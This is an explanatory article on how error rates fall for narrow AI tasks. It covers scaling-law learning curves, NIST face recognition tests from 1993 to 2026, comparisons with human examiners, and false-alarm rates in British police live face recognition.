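# How fast errors fall in narrow AI tasks: rapid gains and lasting plateaus

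## How error rates are measured and how they fall

Narrow artificial intelligence means software for a single well-defined task, such as matching faces, transcribing speech or driving a car. Because the task stays the same while the software changes, researchers can count mistakes on it year after year, and for a few tasks they have done so for decades. These counts help show whether errors on a task fall steadily, drop suddenly below the human level, or stop falling. Records exist for faces, photographs, speech, board games, driving, medical images and predictions of human behaviour, and the pattern differs between them. Most of the large gains since about 2012 came from deep neural networks, which are many-layered models that learn their own features from examples.

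### Counting mistakes

The error rate is the share of attempts that a system gets wrong on a stated set of inputs. A program that mislabels 30 photographs out of 1,000 has an error rate of 3% on those photographs, but its error rate on other photographs may be much higher. To compare systems, researchers use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items plus a scoring rule. One example is ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 object categories.

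A system built to find something can make two kinds of error. It can fail to find what is there, which is called a miss or false negative, or it can report something that is not there, which is called a false alarm or false positive. If a casino uses a camera at the door to check visitors against a database of known card cheats, failing to match a cheat is a miss, and matching an honest visitor to a cheat is a false alarm. The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the casino's owner picks a threshold, the score above which the system declares a match. With the threshold at 0.90, a pair that scores 0.88 is not declared a match.

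Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The table below uses invented figures to show the same software at three settings, run on 10,000 photographs, 1,000 of which show people in the database. The last column gives the result for a test in which half the people are in the database.

| Threshold | Misses among the 1,000 in the database | False alarms among the 9,000 others | Overall error rate | Overall error rate if half are in the database |
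|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10 (1%) | 900 (10%) | 9.1% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 40 (4%) | 90 (1%) | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.90 | 150 (15%) | 9 (0.1%) | 1.6% | 7.6% |

The software is the same in the last two columns, but the strict setting goes from far better than the lax one to clearly worse because the base rate changed. The base rate is how common the thing sought is among the cases examined. At a real casino, it would be tiny. If one visitor in 1,000 is a cheat, the middle setting, which looked excellent in the test, will catch about 10 cheats among 10,000 visitors and stop about 100 honest people, so roughly one alarm in eleven will be right.

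A single "accuracy" for such a system therefore means very little. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report from the American scientific academies, describes the usual way round the problem: set every system's threshold so that all of them produce the same rate of false alarms, say 1 in 10,000, and then compare their misses. (By that yardstick one developer's face-matching errors have roughly halved every year since 2017.)

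A human baseline is the error rate of people on the same items, and it depends on who they are and the test conditions. A trained examiner with ten minutes to compare each pair of faces would set a very different baseline from a student with two seconds. A program is superhuman if it is more accurate than the best people tested on the stated task under the stated conditions. If the best of twenty professional transcribers gets 4% of the words wrong on a set of recordings and a program gets 3% wrong, the program is superhuman on those recordings, but it may not be on others, such as recordings made in a noisy kitchen.

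### How fast errors fall

The most convenient measure of speed is the halving time, the time in which the best published error rate falls by half. If the rate goes from e0 to e1 over t years, the halving time is

T = t / log2(e0/e1)

where the logarithm counts how many halvings lie between the two rates. Suppose errors on some task fall from 8% to 1% in six years. The ratio is 8, which is three halvings, so T is two years.

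If the error rate halves every two years from 8%, accuracy rises from 92% to 96%, then 98%, then 99%. The gains shrink from four points to two to one, so the line looks nearly flat on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%, and progress seems to have stalled. A logarithmic chart of the error rate gives every halving the same height, so the same record is a straight line. The logarithmic chart is the better guide for most purposes, because going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the number of mistakes that somebody has to deal with.

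The formula uses only two points, though. A task on which errors stayed at 8% for five years and then fell to 1% in the sixth would have the same halving time of two years, so the points in between are needed to tell a climb from a jump. Even a climb can look like a jump if the human range is as narrow as some writers hold. If ordinary people get 5% wrong and the best experts get 4% wrong, an error rate that halves every two years would fall from the ordinary level to the expert level in about eight months.

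Scoring rules can make gradual improvement look sudden. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, points out that marking each action right or wrong against an arbitrary cut-off can turn a smooth, slowing curve into an S-shaped one. For example, a transcription program's word error rate might halve at each step, from 40% to 20%, 10% and 5%. If a judge accepts a ten-word sentence only when every word is right, and errors occur independently, the share of accepted sentences rises from under 1% to 11%, 35% and 60%.

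### The learning curve and its floor

A record over time mixes several things: more data, bigger computers, new methods. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of data keep the general method fixed, train it on larger and larger sets of examples, and plot the error. The result is a learning curve, and a common formula for it is

e(n) = a·n^(−b) + c

Here n is the amount of training data and a sets the height of the curve. The exponent b sets its steepness, and c is the floor, the error that more data cannot remove.

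Suppose the error rate with n examples is an^(−b) + c, where a = 1.27, b = 0.3 and the floor c is 0.02. With 1,000 examples the error rate is 18%. Each tenfold increase in data halves the part above the floor, since 10^0.3 is almost exactly 2. The error rate therefore falls to 10%, 6%, 4%, 3% and, at 100 million examples, 2.5%. The first tenfold increase removes eight percentage points and the last removes half a point. On a logarithmic chart, the line starts out nearly straight and then flattens, although the exponent stays the same.

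If there is no floor and the supply of data doubles every D years, the two formulas together imply that the error halves every D/b years. With data doubling yearly, an exponent of 0.3 gives a halving time of a little over three years, and an exponent of 0.07 gives about fourteen. This is one way progress can stay steady over time despite strongly diminishing returns to data, as long as the data grows exponentially.

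Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, measured how error fell as training data grew for four kinds of task in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained leading models of the day on slices of a large data set, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the best-performing model size at each step. The work used roughly 50 years of processor time.

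Hestness and colleagues described three regions in how error changes as training data grows. With very little data, a model can only guess. On ImageNet, networks trained on fewer than about 25 pictures per category were wrong nearly as often as if they had guessed at random among 1,000 categories. With more data, error enters a power-law region, where it falls along a straight line if both axes are logarithmic. In the third region, the curve flattens out because the remaining error is irreducible. The researchers expected this floor in most real applications but reached it only on toy problems.

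The exponents they measured in the middle region vary widely. The last column of the table is 2 to the power 1/b, where b is the exponent.

| Task | What they counted | Exponent b | Growth in data that halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | Wrong first guesses | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Transcribing speech | Wrong characters | 0.296–0.299 | 10 times |
| Translating German to English | Wrong word pieces | 0.128 | about 225 times |
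| Predicting the next character of a text | Prediction loss | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word of a text | Prediction loss | 0.066–0.070 | 20,000 to 36,000 times |

Prediction loss measures how little probability the model gave to the right continuation, so it is not an error rate. The exponents were also much smaller than the 0.5 or 1 that classical theory predicts, so real tasks needed far more data than textbooks implied. The exponent also depended on the scoring rule. For the same networks and images, it rose from 0.309 to 0.488 when the researchers counted an image as correct if the true label was among the network's five best guesses.

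Two other findings have remained influential. First, a speech model kept at a fixed small size stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, while a model three to four times larger kept improving until about 860 hours. Both curves flattened because the models were too small, not because the task's error rate could fall no further. Second, better designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. On word prediction, two quite different kinds of network had nearly the same exponent. If that held generally, a new method would produce a one-time gain, and errors would then fall at the old rate. Engineers could also use the curves to plan. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), the successor to *Deep Learning Scaling*, used them to project how much data each field would need to reach a target error rate, with language needing the most.

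### What later work has changed

The formula has held up fairly well, including outside neural networks. For *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, Ding (2026) had 127 graduate students fit it to older methods on 18 tabular data sets. It fitted well in 77.7% of 1,648 curves, although the curves for classification tasks measured ranking quality rather than error rate. But students who followed the same instructions on the same data got exponents that typically differed by about 14%, because they had cleaned and encoded the data differently. With an exponent of 0.3, halving the error takes about ten times the data, and a 14% difference in the exponent changes that to anything from eight to fifteen times.

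Researchers now disagree about whether a network's design can change the exponent. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks to predict the forces between atoms. Networks with rotational symmetry built in improved more steeply than those without, so the gap widened as training grew. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper on language models, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that generic features of the networks fix the exponent for data at about one third, and that design changes only the height of the curve. They say this hypothesis needs more testing. The two claims concern different tasks and can both be true, but the atomic-force result is a counterexample to the general rule that design never affects the exponent.

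One third is also far from the 0.07 in the table. Much of the gap probably comes from how the two fits treat the floor, or irreducible loss. Liu and Gore subtract it before they measure the slope, whereas the Baidu team fitted its language curves without one. If a curve is bending towards a floor, a fit that leaves the floor out gives a shallower slope.

Choosing which data to train on can also reduce error. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) reported that discarding the less useful training images made error fall faster than a power law on three image benchmarks, including ImageNet. However, *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) reported that methods which score each example and keep the best ones fail when they keep 30% of the data or less, the range where the largest savings were expected.

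Error does not always fall smoothly as training data grows. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, trained 28 learning methods on 265 data sets and found significant irregularities in about 14% of the learning curves. In some, error rose with more data, and in a few it dropped abruptly. The share of irregular curves ranged from 1.5% for simple decision trees to 28% for small neural networks, and was higher for some older methods. For large language models, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results and found that performance on practical tasks closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. A smooth curve for prediction loss is therefore weak evidence for a smooth curve on a practical task.

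### Why errors stop falling

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) explains why error might follow a power law, using a deliberately simple model that can produce any exponent. Novikov works with a similar model. In Hutter's model, a learner handles a situation correctly if it has met it before and fails otherwise. If situation k turns up with probability p_k, the expected error after n examples is the sum over all situations of p_k(1 − p_k)^n. This error falls exponentially when all situations are equally common, but more slowly, as a power law, when there is a long tail of ever rarer situations. On this account, the shape of the curve reflects the task more than the learner. For neural networks, the model has a large omission because it leaves out generalisation, the ability to handle a new case because it resembles an old one.

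Error can plateau even when more data would eventually reduce it. Suppose a learner errs only on situations it hasn't met, and that 95% of inputs come from 100 common situations and the other 5% from a million rare ones, all equally rare. After 1,000 examples, the learner has met practically all the common situations and its error is 5.0%. After a million examples, its error is still 4.8%, and it takes about 14 million to halve the original 5%. Someone who saw only the results between the first thousand and the first million examples would probably conclude that the method had reached its limit.

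A plateau is a period in which the best error rate hardly falls although people keep working on the task. Several things can cause one:

- Irreducible error remains for any system when the input does not determine the answer, as when a blurred face fits two people equally well.
- Label noise, meaning wrong or ambiguous answers in the test set's own answer key, costs even a perfect system some marks.
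- A method can be exhausted, like the small speech model after 170 hours of audio, so that progress waits for a larger model or a new idea.
- Rare cases may account for most of the remaining errors, and ordinary training data contains too few of them.
- Distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use, can keep errors high in the field while test scores improve.
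- A benchmark can be too easy to show progress, a state called saturation, in which the remaining errors no longer separate good systems from better ones.

It is seldom possible to tell from the shape of the curve which of these is at work. Fitting the formula to estimate c can be misleading. In *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, Ignatov (2026) simulated curves whose true floor was zero and fitted a power law with a floor to them. Depending on the shape of the curve, the fit attributed anywhere from 1% to 98% of the remaining error to a floor that did not exist. Across 117 published curves of error against resources such as computing power or model size, the median figure was 96%, but a curve with no floor could also produce that result. The paper is a single-author preprint, but its warning is consistent with the example of the rare situations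 above.

Evidence from outside the error curve is more useful for judging whether a machine has reached the floor, the lowest achievable error rate. Hestness and colleagues suggested measuring human performance. If people given exactly the same input make fewer mistakes than the best machine, the machine has not reached the floor. But a machine that matches people may still be far above it.

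## Face recognition in government tests, 1993 to 2026

Face recognition has one of the longest error records of any narrow task. US government agencies began testing it in 1993, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run the main tests since 2002. Developers cannot train their software on the test photographs because NIST keeps them hidden.

The record covers two tasks. In one-to-one matching, a program compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. A passport gate does this, for example, when it checks a traveller's face against the passport photograph. In one-to-many search, the program compares one photograph with a database, for example when police search millions of arrest photographs for an unknown suspect.

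False alarms are a much bigger problem in search, because each person in the database could be wrongly matched. A program that wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in 1,000 might be good enough for some passport gates, but in a search of 12 million people it would produce about 12,000 false matches. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) calculated in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* that a program can wrongly accept only about one pair of strangers in 5 billion if just one in 400 searches for people who are not in a database that size is to raise a false alarm.

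### How the tests work

Developers send NIST finished software, and NIST runs it on its own computers without training or adjusting it. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reported on 127 programs. Its main collection held 26.6 million portrait photographs of 12.3 million people, mostly police mugshots. The tests do not cover what police do with a match, which matters for wrongful arrests. NIST published its main results on demographic gaps separately.

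A modern program finds the face in a photograph, and a deep neural network turns it into a list of numbers called a template. During training, the developer adjusts the network until photographs of the same person give similar lists and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. The program then scores how similar two lists are, often by treating them as arrows x and y and taking the cosine of the angle between them, s = (x·y)/(|x||y|). With invented lists of only two numbers, a stored face (0.8, 0.6) and a new photograph (0.6, 0.8) score 0.96, while the stored face and a stranger at (−0.6, 0.8) score 0. Real templates are longer, and the most accurate program of 2018 used 1,024 bytes per face.

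NIST tests face searching by running two sets of searches against a database of faces. In the 2018 test of 12 million people, it measured the miss rate with about 154,000 searches for people in the database and the false-alarm rate with about 331,000 searches for people who were not in it.

NIST counts misses in two ways. In the first, the program always returns a ranked list of candidates, whatever their scores, for someone to check, and the search counts as a miss if the right person is not at the top. This suits a detective with one photograph and plenty of time. In the second, the program returns only candidates that score above a threshold, so a search can also miss when the right person ranks first but scores too low. This suits a licensing office that receives tens of thousands of photographs a day and cannot check a list for each.

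### Better algorithms and better photographs, 1993 to 2010

The early results are for one-to-one matching, with the threshold set so that programs accepted one in 1,000 pairs of strangers as a match. The first three miss rates below come from *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics* (Jackson, 2007). The last comes from the test's own results, in *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Experimental Results* (Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues).

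| Year | Misses | Photographs | Halving time since the previous test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 79% | Low-resolution studio portraits taken on different days | – |
| 1997 | 54% | The same | 7.3 years |
| 2002 | 20% | Low-resolution US visa photographs | 3.5 years |
| 2006 | 1% | New high-resolution portraits | 11 months |

These error rates count misses, which are true matches that the programs rejected. Government Executive's *Picture This* (2007) wrongly described the 20% rate from 2002 as innocent people falsely identified as security risks.

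The 1993 figure comes from researchers who later rebuilt eigenfaces, a well-known method of the time, and ran it under a 1996 test procedure. A person had to mark the eye positions for it, whereas the 1997 program worked without help, so progress in those four years was probably greater than the drop from 79% to 54% suggests. The record also covers only the leading systems. Live Science's *Feds* reported that some of the 13 groups in the 2006 test did no better than the 2002 results.

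The photographs changed as well as the software between the 20% and 1% results, so the fall does not by itself show that the software suddenly began improving faster. The 2002 pictures came from the State Department's archive of Mexican visa applications, with about 75 pixels between the eyes. The 2006 pictures came from six-megapixel cameras at the University of Notre Dame, with about 400 pixels between the eyes. The two Notre Dame photographs of a person were taken at most eight months apart, compared with up to three years for the visa photographs.

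To separate the two causes, Phillips and colleagues also ran the 2006 programs on the old visa photographs, and the best one missed 2.6%. Better algorithms had therefore cut errors by a factor of 7.7, while the total improvement was a factor of 20 or more. Algorithms account for about 2.9 of the 4.3 halvings in the error rate, or two thirds of the progress.

Even 7.7-fold probably overstates the improvement. The 20% for 2002 represented three leading programs, but the 2.6% came from a single Toshiba program that was designed for small, passport-like pictures and did much worse on other photographs. The next four programs missed about 5% of the visa matches, and using that figure would make the improvement about fourfold.

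Phillips and colleagues also ran one old method, unchanged, on every set of photographs. It missed 80% of matches on the visa pictures and 39% on the Notre Dame portraits, so better photographs alone halved its errors. Lighting made an even larger difference for the best programs of 2006. Their lowest miss rate was 0.8% when both photographs had controlled lighting and 11% when one did not.

NIST used the visa photographs again in 2010. Grother, Quinn and Phillips (2011), in *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010*, reported a best miss rate of 0.3%. On the same photographs and at the same false-alarm rate, the best miss rate had been 20% in 2002 and 2.6% in 2006. It halved about every 16 months between 2002 and 2006, and about every 15 months between 2006 and 2010. This is about as fast as any later improvement in the record, and it came before the field adopted deep neural networks.

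Phillips, Grother and Micheals estimate that errors on studio-like portraits fell by a factor of about 1,000 in twenty years. The figures above show a somewhat smaller drop, from 79% to 0.3% in 17 years, which is a factor of about 260, or eight halvings.

### Searching 1.6 million people, 2010 to 2018

The 2010 test also included searches of 1.6 million criminal records. The best program ranked the right person first in about 92% of searches and among the top fifty in 97%. Mugshots were harder to match than visa photographs because pose, lighting and expression varied more.

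Progress on this task was slow for the next three years. Four groups entered both the 2010 and the 2013 tests, and SecureIDNews' *NIST* reported that they had improved by 10% to almost 30%. One group's error rate fell from 8.9% to 6.4% over roughly three and a half years. At that rate, errors would take more than seven years to halve, and at the rate of a group that improved by only 10%, they would take more than twenty. The best published miss rates for the two tests, about 8% and 4.1%, suggest a somewhat faster fall, but still a halving time of about three and a half years.

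Errors then fell sharply. In 2018 Grother and colleagues rebuilt the 2013 test exactly, with the same photographs of 1.6 million people, and ran new programs on it. The two sets of programs are 56 months apart.

| What counted as success | Misses, October 2013 | Misses, June 2018 | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person among the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% | 13 months |
| Right person ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% | 13.5 months |
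| Right person above a strict threshold | 9.7% | 1.6% | 21.5 months |

With the strict threshold, one in 1,000 searches for people who were not in the database raised a false alarm. Programs from at least 28 developers beat the best program of 2013. Grother and colleagues attributed the gains to developers replacing older methods entirely with the deep neural networks that had transformed image classification from 2012. These networks handled poor photographs and faces turned away from the camera far better than the older methods did.

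At least part of the improvement came late and fast, with some developers cutting their misses by up to a factor of five between February and June 2018. A company that adopted the new method late could make up several years of progress in a few months, so its own results would improve suddenly even if the lowest miss rate in the field fell more smoothly.

Errors took much longer to halve at the strict threshold because it requires a high score as well as the top rank. When only the ranking counts, a weak score can be enough if it is higher than everyone else's in the database. With a threshold, the right person's score must also exceed nearly all the false-match scores from hundreds of thousands of searches for people who are not in the database. The highest of those scores come from twins and close lookalikes, and a better network does not necessarily lower them.

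A few people were in the 2013 database under more than one identity, so a program could find the right person and have the result counted as a false alarm. High scores from such matches raise the threshold needed to keep false alarms at one in 1,000, which adds misses. Grother and colleagues suspected this fault because programs did worse on the old photographs than on the new ones at the strictest settings, but better at most other settings. Labeling errors in the test therefore probably explain part of the slower halving.

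The slow progress from 2010 to 2013 is harder to interpret because it was in searches of mugshots, while the fast progress up to 2010 was in one-to-one matching of visa photographs. The two periods therefore do not form one curve. The older methods may have reached their limit, and the sudden improvement under a new method is consistent with that, but they may have reached it only on the harder photographs.

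### Searching 12 million people, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 NIST also introduced a newer, harder set of photographs and a database of 12 million people. The best program, from Microsoft, failed to rank the right person first in 0.45% of searches. When false alarms were limited to one search in 1,000, another developer's program had the lowest miss rate, 10.7%.

Misses at the top rank rose slowly as the database grew, so its size was not the main difficulty. They grew roughly as N^b, where N is the number of people in the database and b was 0.17 for the Microsoft program. Doubling the database therefore added about 12% to that program's misses. Increasing it from 640,000 people to 12 million, nearly nineteen times as many, raised the miss rate only from 0.27% to 0.45%.

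Weak match scores were a bigger problem. In 2018, for at least 10% of the photographs, the correct match could score too low to distinguish from a false one, so a person had to decide. A year later, NIST (2019) put the share at 5% or more. By early 2021, Grother and colleagues found that the rate at which the most accurate programs failed to rank the correct person first was approaching 0.1%. When limited to one false alarm per 1,000 searches, the two best programs missed between 3% and 5%.

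Some of the apparent progress came from a cleaner test. In March 2020 NIST lowered every program's miss rate by removing photographs that should not have been in the test, mostly side views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and pictures hanging on walls behind the intended person. The effect may have been large, because the 2018 results already listed a corrected figure of 0.27% beside the raw 0.45%. If so, unsuitable photographs caused about 40% of the best program's apparent misses, and comparing the raw figure with any later one exaggerates how much the software improved.

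NEC, a Japanese electronics company that has led many of these tests, announced a miss rate of 0.12% on 12 million people in January 2024 and 0.07% in March 2025. NEC (2026) most recently reported 0.06%, citing NIST's table of 13 February 2026. Taken at face value, these figures show errors halving in 26 months, about half the speed of 2013 to 2018. The drop from 0.07% to 0.06% is too small to establish a trend. If NIST still uses about 154,000 searches for people in the database, 0.06% is about 92 failures, only about 15 fewer than at 0.07%.

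These are the company's own statements about NIST's results, and they can't be treated as a direct continuation of the strict-threshold series of 10.7% in 2018 and 3–5% in 2021. NEC cites the table of results with a threshold, and the 2025 mugshot figures on NIST's one-to-many results page allowed three false alarms per 1,000 searches, while the earlier series allowed one. This small difference could matter a great deal, because the miss rates of the two best programs of 2021 stayed fairly flat until the threshold limited false alarms to about one in 400 searches, then rose steeply. A limit of three in 1,000 is slightly looser than that, so it falls just before the steep rise.

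The bend may since have become less of a problem. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) listed a miss rate of 0.15% for NEC at one false alarm per 1,000 searches. If that result is for the same 12 million people, strict-threshold misses fell by a factor of at least twenty in a little over three years, faster than in the earlier repeat test. Cleaner records, as well as better software, could have contributed.

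The lead has since changed hands. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), the identification business of a French group, claimed first place in all of NIST's mugshot searches in August 2026, including the search of 12 million people, but gave no miss rates. For searches with border photographs, it claimed more than 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry.

### Where errors have stopped falling

Progress now depends heavily on the type of photograph. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, Klare (2025) used NIST's public results of April 2025 to compare the ten best one-to-one programs less than three years old with the ten best older ones. The right-hand column below gives the halving time that each improvement implies.

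| Photographs | Reduction in errors over three years | Implied halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | Almost none | – |
| Border photographs matched to visa photographs | 1.5-fold | 5 years |
| Pictures from border kiosks | 1.3-fold | 8 years |
| Faces turned more than 45 degrees | More than 3-fold | Under 2 years |

Klare works for ROC, a company that sells face recognition, and he was arguing for new tests as well as reporting results. He noted that in one-to-many mugshot searches, errors were still falling and the best programs still differed clearly. One-to-one mugshot matching may therefore be saturated only at the thresholds NIST reports, which allow one false match in 100,000 or one million comparisons. Klare suggested measuring at one in 10 million or 100 million instead.

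He also argued that progress is now fastest on unconstrained photographs, which are taken without control over pose or lighting. The kiosk pictures are an exception. In 2021 Grother and colleagues found that even the more accurate programs often had search error rates above 20% on such pictures, because the camera had cut off part of the face or the person was looking down. That left a lot of room for improvement, but Klare's comparison shows only a small gain. Turned heads may have been easier to handle because a network can learn from more examples how a face looks from the side, whereas it can't recover the part of a face that the camera missed.

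Grother and colleagues attributed most of the remaining errors in cooperative portraits to ageing, injury and poor image quality. To measure the effect of ageing, they stored the earliest photograph of each of 3.1 million adults and searched with 10.3 million later ones. The table shows how often four of the 2018 programs failed to rank the right person first, grouped by the time between the photographs.

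| Program | 2 years | 10 years | 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-4 | 0.32% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Yitu-2 | 0.66% | 1.2% | 3.3% |
| Megvii-0 | 0.94% | 4.7% | 11.1% |
| RankOne-2 | 2.12% | 7.1% | 15.4% |

Even the best program made five times as many errors after 18 years as after two. But it missed fewer people after 18 years than the last program in the table did after two, so in 2018 most errors from ageing could still be reduced. Better software has since reduced them, and taking a new photograph every few years, as passport offices do, reduces them further.

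Grother and colleagues tested twins by putting one in a database of about 640,000 people and searching for the other. For identical twins, the five programs they reported almost always returned the wrong twin as the top candidate. For fraternal twins, the programs avoided this mistake in about a third of cases, mostly when the twins were of different sexes. The wrong matches often had similarity scores high enough to pass a strict threshold.

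By a rough calculation, twins alone could use up the allowance for false alarms. The US twin birth rate was about 3.4% in 2016, but it had doubled since 1980, so perhaps 2% of the adults in NIST's database are twins. That would make about 6,600 of the 331,000 people in the searches that should find nobody. If one in twenty of those twins had a lookalike sibling in the database, they would produce all 331 false alarms allowed at a rate of one per 1,000 searches. The threshold would then have to rise, causing more missed matches for everyone else. An ordinary portrait may not contain enough information to tell identical twins apart, in which case no program that sees only the photograph could avoid this error. Klare suggests using other records, such as a note that a person has a twin.

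Wrong labels also limit how far measured error rates can fall. In 2018, the Microsoft program failed to place the right person in the top fifty in 0.06% of searches when the database held everyone's past photographs. Grother and colleagues noted that the best programs' failure rate on this measure was close to the rate of clerical mislabelling. Klare asked whether today's best programs all fail on the same mugshots, and whether the programs or the labels are wrong when they do. He proposed that NIST examine the remaining failures individually, which could show whether the plateau in mugshot matching comes from bad labels, twins or poor photographs.

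### Machines and people

The first comparisons with people tested students on strangers' faces. In *Face Recognition Algorithms Surpass Humans Matching Faces over Changes in Illumination* (2007), O'Toole and colleagues had people and seven programs judge whether pairs of photographs taken in different lighting showed the same person. Three programs beat the people on difficult pairs, and six beat them on easy ones.

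For the 2006 government test, Phillips and colleagues repeated the comparison with 26 undergraduates. Each student saw 80 pairs of faces for two seconds per pair and rated how sure they were that the two photographs showed the same person. One program, from Tsinghua University, did better than the students, and two others did about as well. Six of the seven programs matched or beat the students at a false alarm rate of 5%.

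MIT Technology Review's *Better Face-Recognition Software* (2007) concluded that the best programs were more accurate than most humans, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The researchers chose pairs on which about half of eight programs had failed, so the experiment left out pairs that every program got wrong, where people might have done better. It also tested people at false-alarm rates of 5% and above, far above the one in 1,000 used for the programs. The two-second limit probably mattered less, because an earlier study had found people about equally accurate with unlimited time. But all the faces were unfamiliar, and people are much better at recognising faces they know.

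Programs took longer to recognize faces in ordinary photographs from the web. The usual benchmark was Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs of well-known people. In *DeepFace* (2014), Taigman and colleagues at Facebook and Tel Aviv University reported that a deep neural network judged 97.35% of the benchmark's pairs of photographs correctly, compared with 97.53% for people. The network was trained on about four million photographs of some 4,000 people. This was a milestone for uncontrolled pictures, but Grother and colleagues called the benchmark an easy task because it compares pairs at very high false-match rates. If a program wrongly accepted 2.65% of strangers, a search of 12 million people would return more than 300,000 false matches.

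The most informative comparison tested programs against trained experts. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), by Phillips, Yates and colleagues, used 20 pairs of frontal photographs chosen to be very hard. The people tested included super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, and forensic face examiners, who compare faces professionally and had three months and their usual tools. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen pair showing the same person gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen pair showing different people, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

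| People | Median score | Program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.68 | 2015 | 0.68 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 | 2016 | 0.76 |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 | 2017, first program | 0.85 |
| Forensic face examiners | 0.93 | 2017, second program | 0.96 |

On these pairs, programs went from the level of a typical student to above the level of a typical forensic examiner in about two years. The shortfall from a perfect score fell from 0.32 to 0.04, halving three times, or once every eight months. This rate is rough because there were only 20 pairs, but the scores rose quickly over four results rather than in a single jump. Some examiners scored higher than the best program, so it was not strictly superhuman. Combining its judgement with one examiner's worked better than combining the judgements of two examiners.

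When programs passed people therefore depends strongly on the photographs. Programs reached student level by about 2006 on frontal portraits with changed lighting, but only around 2015 on the hardest frontal pairs, where they took another two years to reach the level of the typical expert. None of these experiments gives a human baseline for searching millions of photographs, because nobody can compare one face with 12 million others.

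## Face recognition in police and commercial use

The best programs in NIST's tests now miss fewer than one mugshot in 1,000, yet police have jailed innocent people after face recognition misidentified them. Police and shops often use worse photographs than NIST does, and they scan many more innocent people than wanted ones. The people who check a match may also defer to the software.

### A crowd of 100,000

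Suppose police point a camera at 100,000 passers-by, 10 of whom are wanted. If the software misses 10% of wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 9 wanted people and about 100 innocent ones. Officers who stop everyone it flags will be wrong about eleven times out of twelve, even though the software classifies 99.9% of the faces correctly.

| Wanted people in the crowd | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
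|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.9 | 1 | 47% |

In the second row, the false-alarm rate is a hundred times lower, and nine alarms in ten are right. The third row has the same software but only one wanted person, so an alarm is again more likely to be wrong than right.

A longer police list also adds false alarms, roughly in proportion to its length.

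### Live recognition in Britain

Live face recognition compares the faces passing a camera with a watchlist of photographs of people the police are looking for. Jacques (2025), in *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*, reported that police in England and Wales had scanned 13.3 million faces in 613 deployments since 2015, about three quarters of them in 2024 and 2025. According to POST, the UK Parliament's research office, 13 of the 43 forces there used live face recognition by March 2026.

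In an early trial at the Champions League football final in Cardiff in June 2017, the software raised 2,470 alerts, and by South Wales Police's own count 2,297 of them were wrong. Only 7% were right, much as in the first row of the table above.

In 2022 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested a newer version of NEC's NeoFace software for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. Its researchers sent people they had recruited through the crowds at five real deployments, saved the video and later ran it against their own watchlists. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) compares the results with those of earlier versions. The last row below gives the Met's own figures for actual use.

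| Software and setting | Watchlist | People on the list found | False alarms per face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier NeoFace versions, four deployments | 2,000–4,000 | 72% | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| 2022 test, long list | 10,000 | 89% | 0.017% (1 in 6,000) |
| 2022 test, short list | 1,000 | 89% | 0.002% (1 in 60,000) |
| Met deployments, September 2024 to September 2025 | About 16,800 in January 2026 | Unknown | 0.0003% (1 in 300,000) |

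With a watchlist of about 3,000, the 2022 software would have raised false alarms for roughly 0.005% of faces, a twentieth of the rate for the earlier versions. Misses fell much less, from 28% to 11%. The false-alarm rates are rough because the researchers compared the video with 178,000 custody photographs and scaled the results down to watchlists of realistic size. At the default threshold of 0.60, only seven recruits set off a false alarm, even against the full set of photographs.

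The last row comes from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), which summarises the force's latest annual report. Cameras scanned more than three million faces and raised 10 false alerts, and the deployments led to 962 arrests. No false alert led to an arrest, and officers spoke to six of the ten people for under five minutes each. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives the commissioner's figure of 12 false alerts for all of 2025, so the rate had hardly changed.

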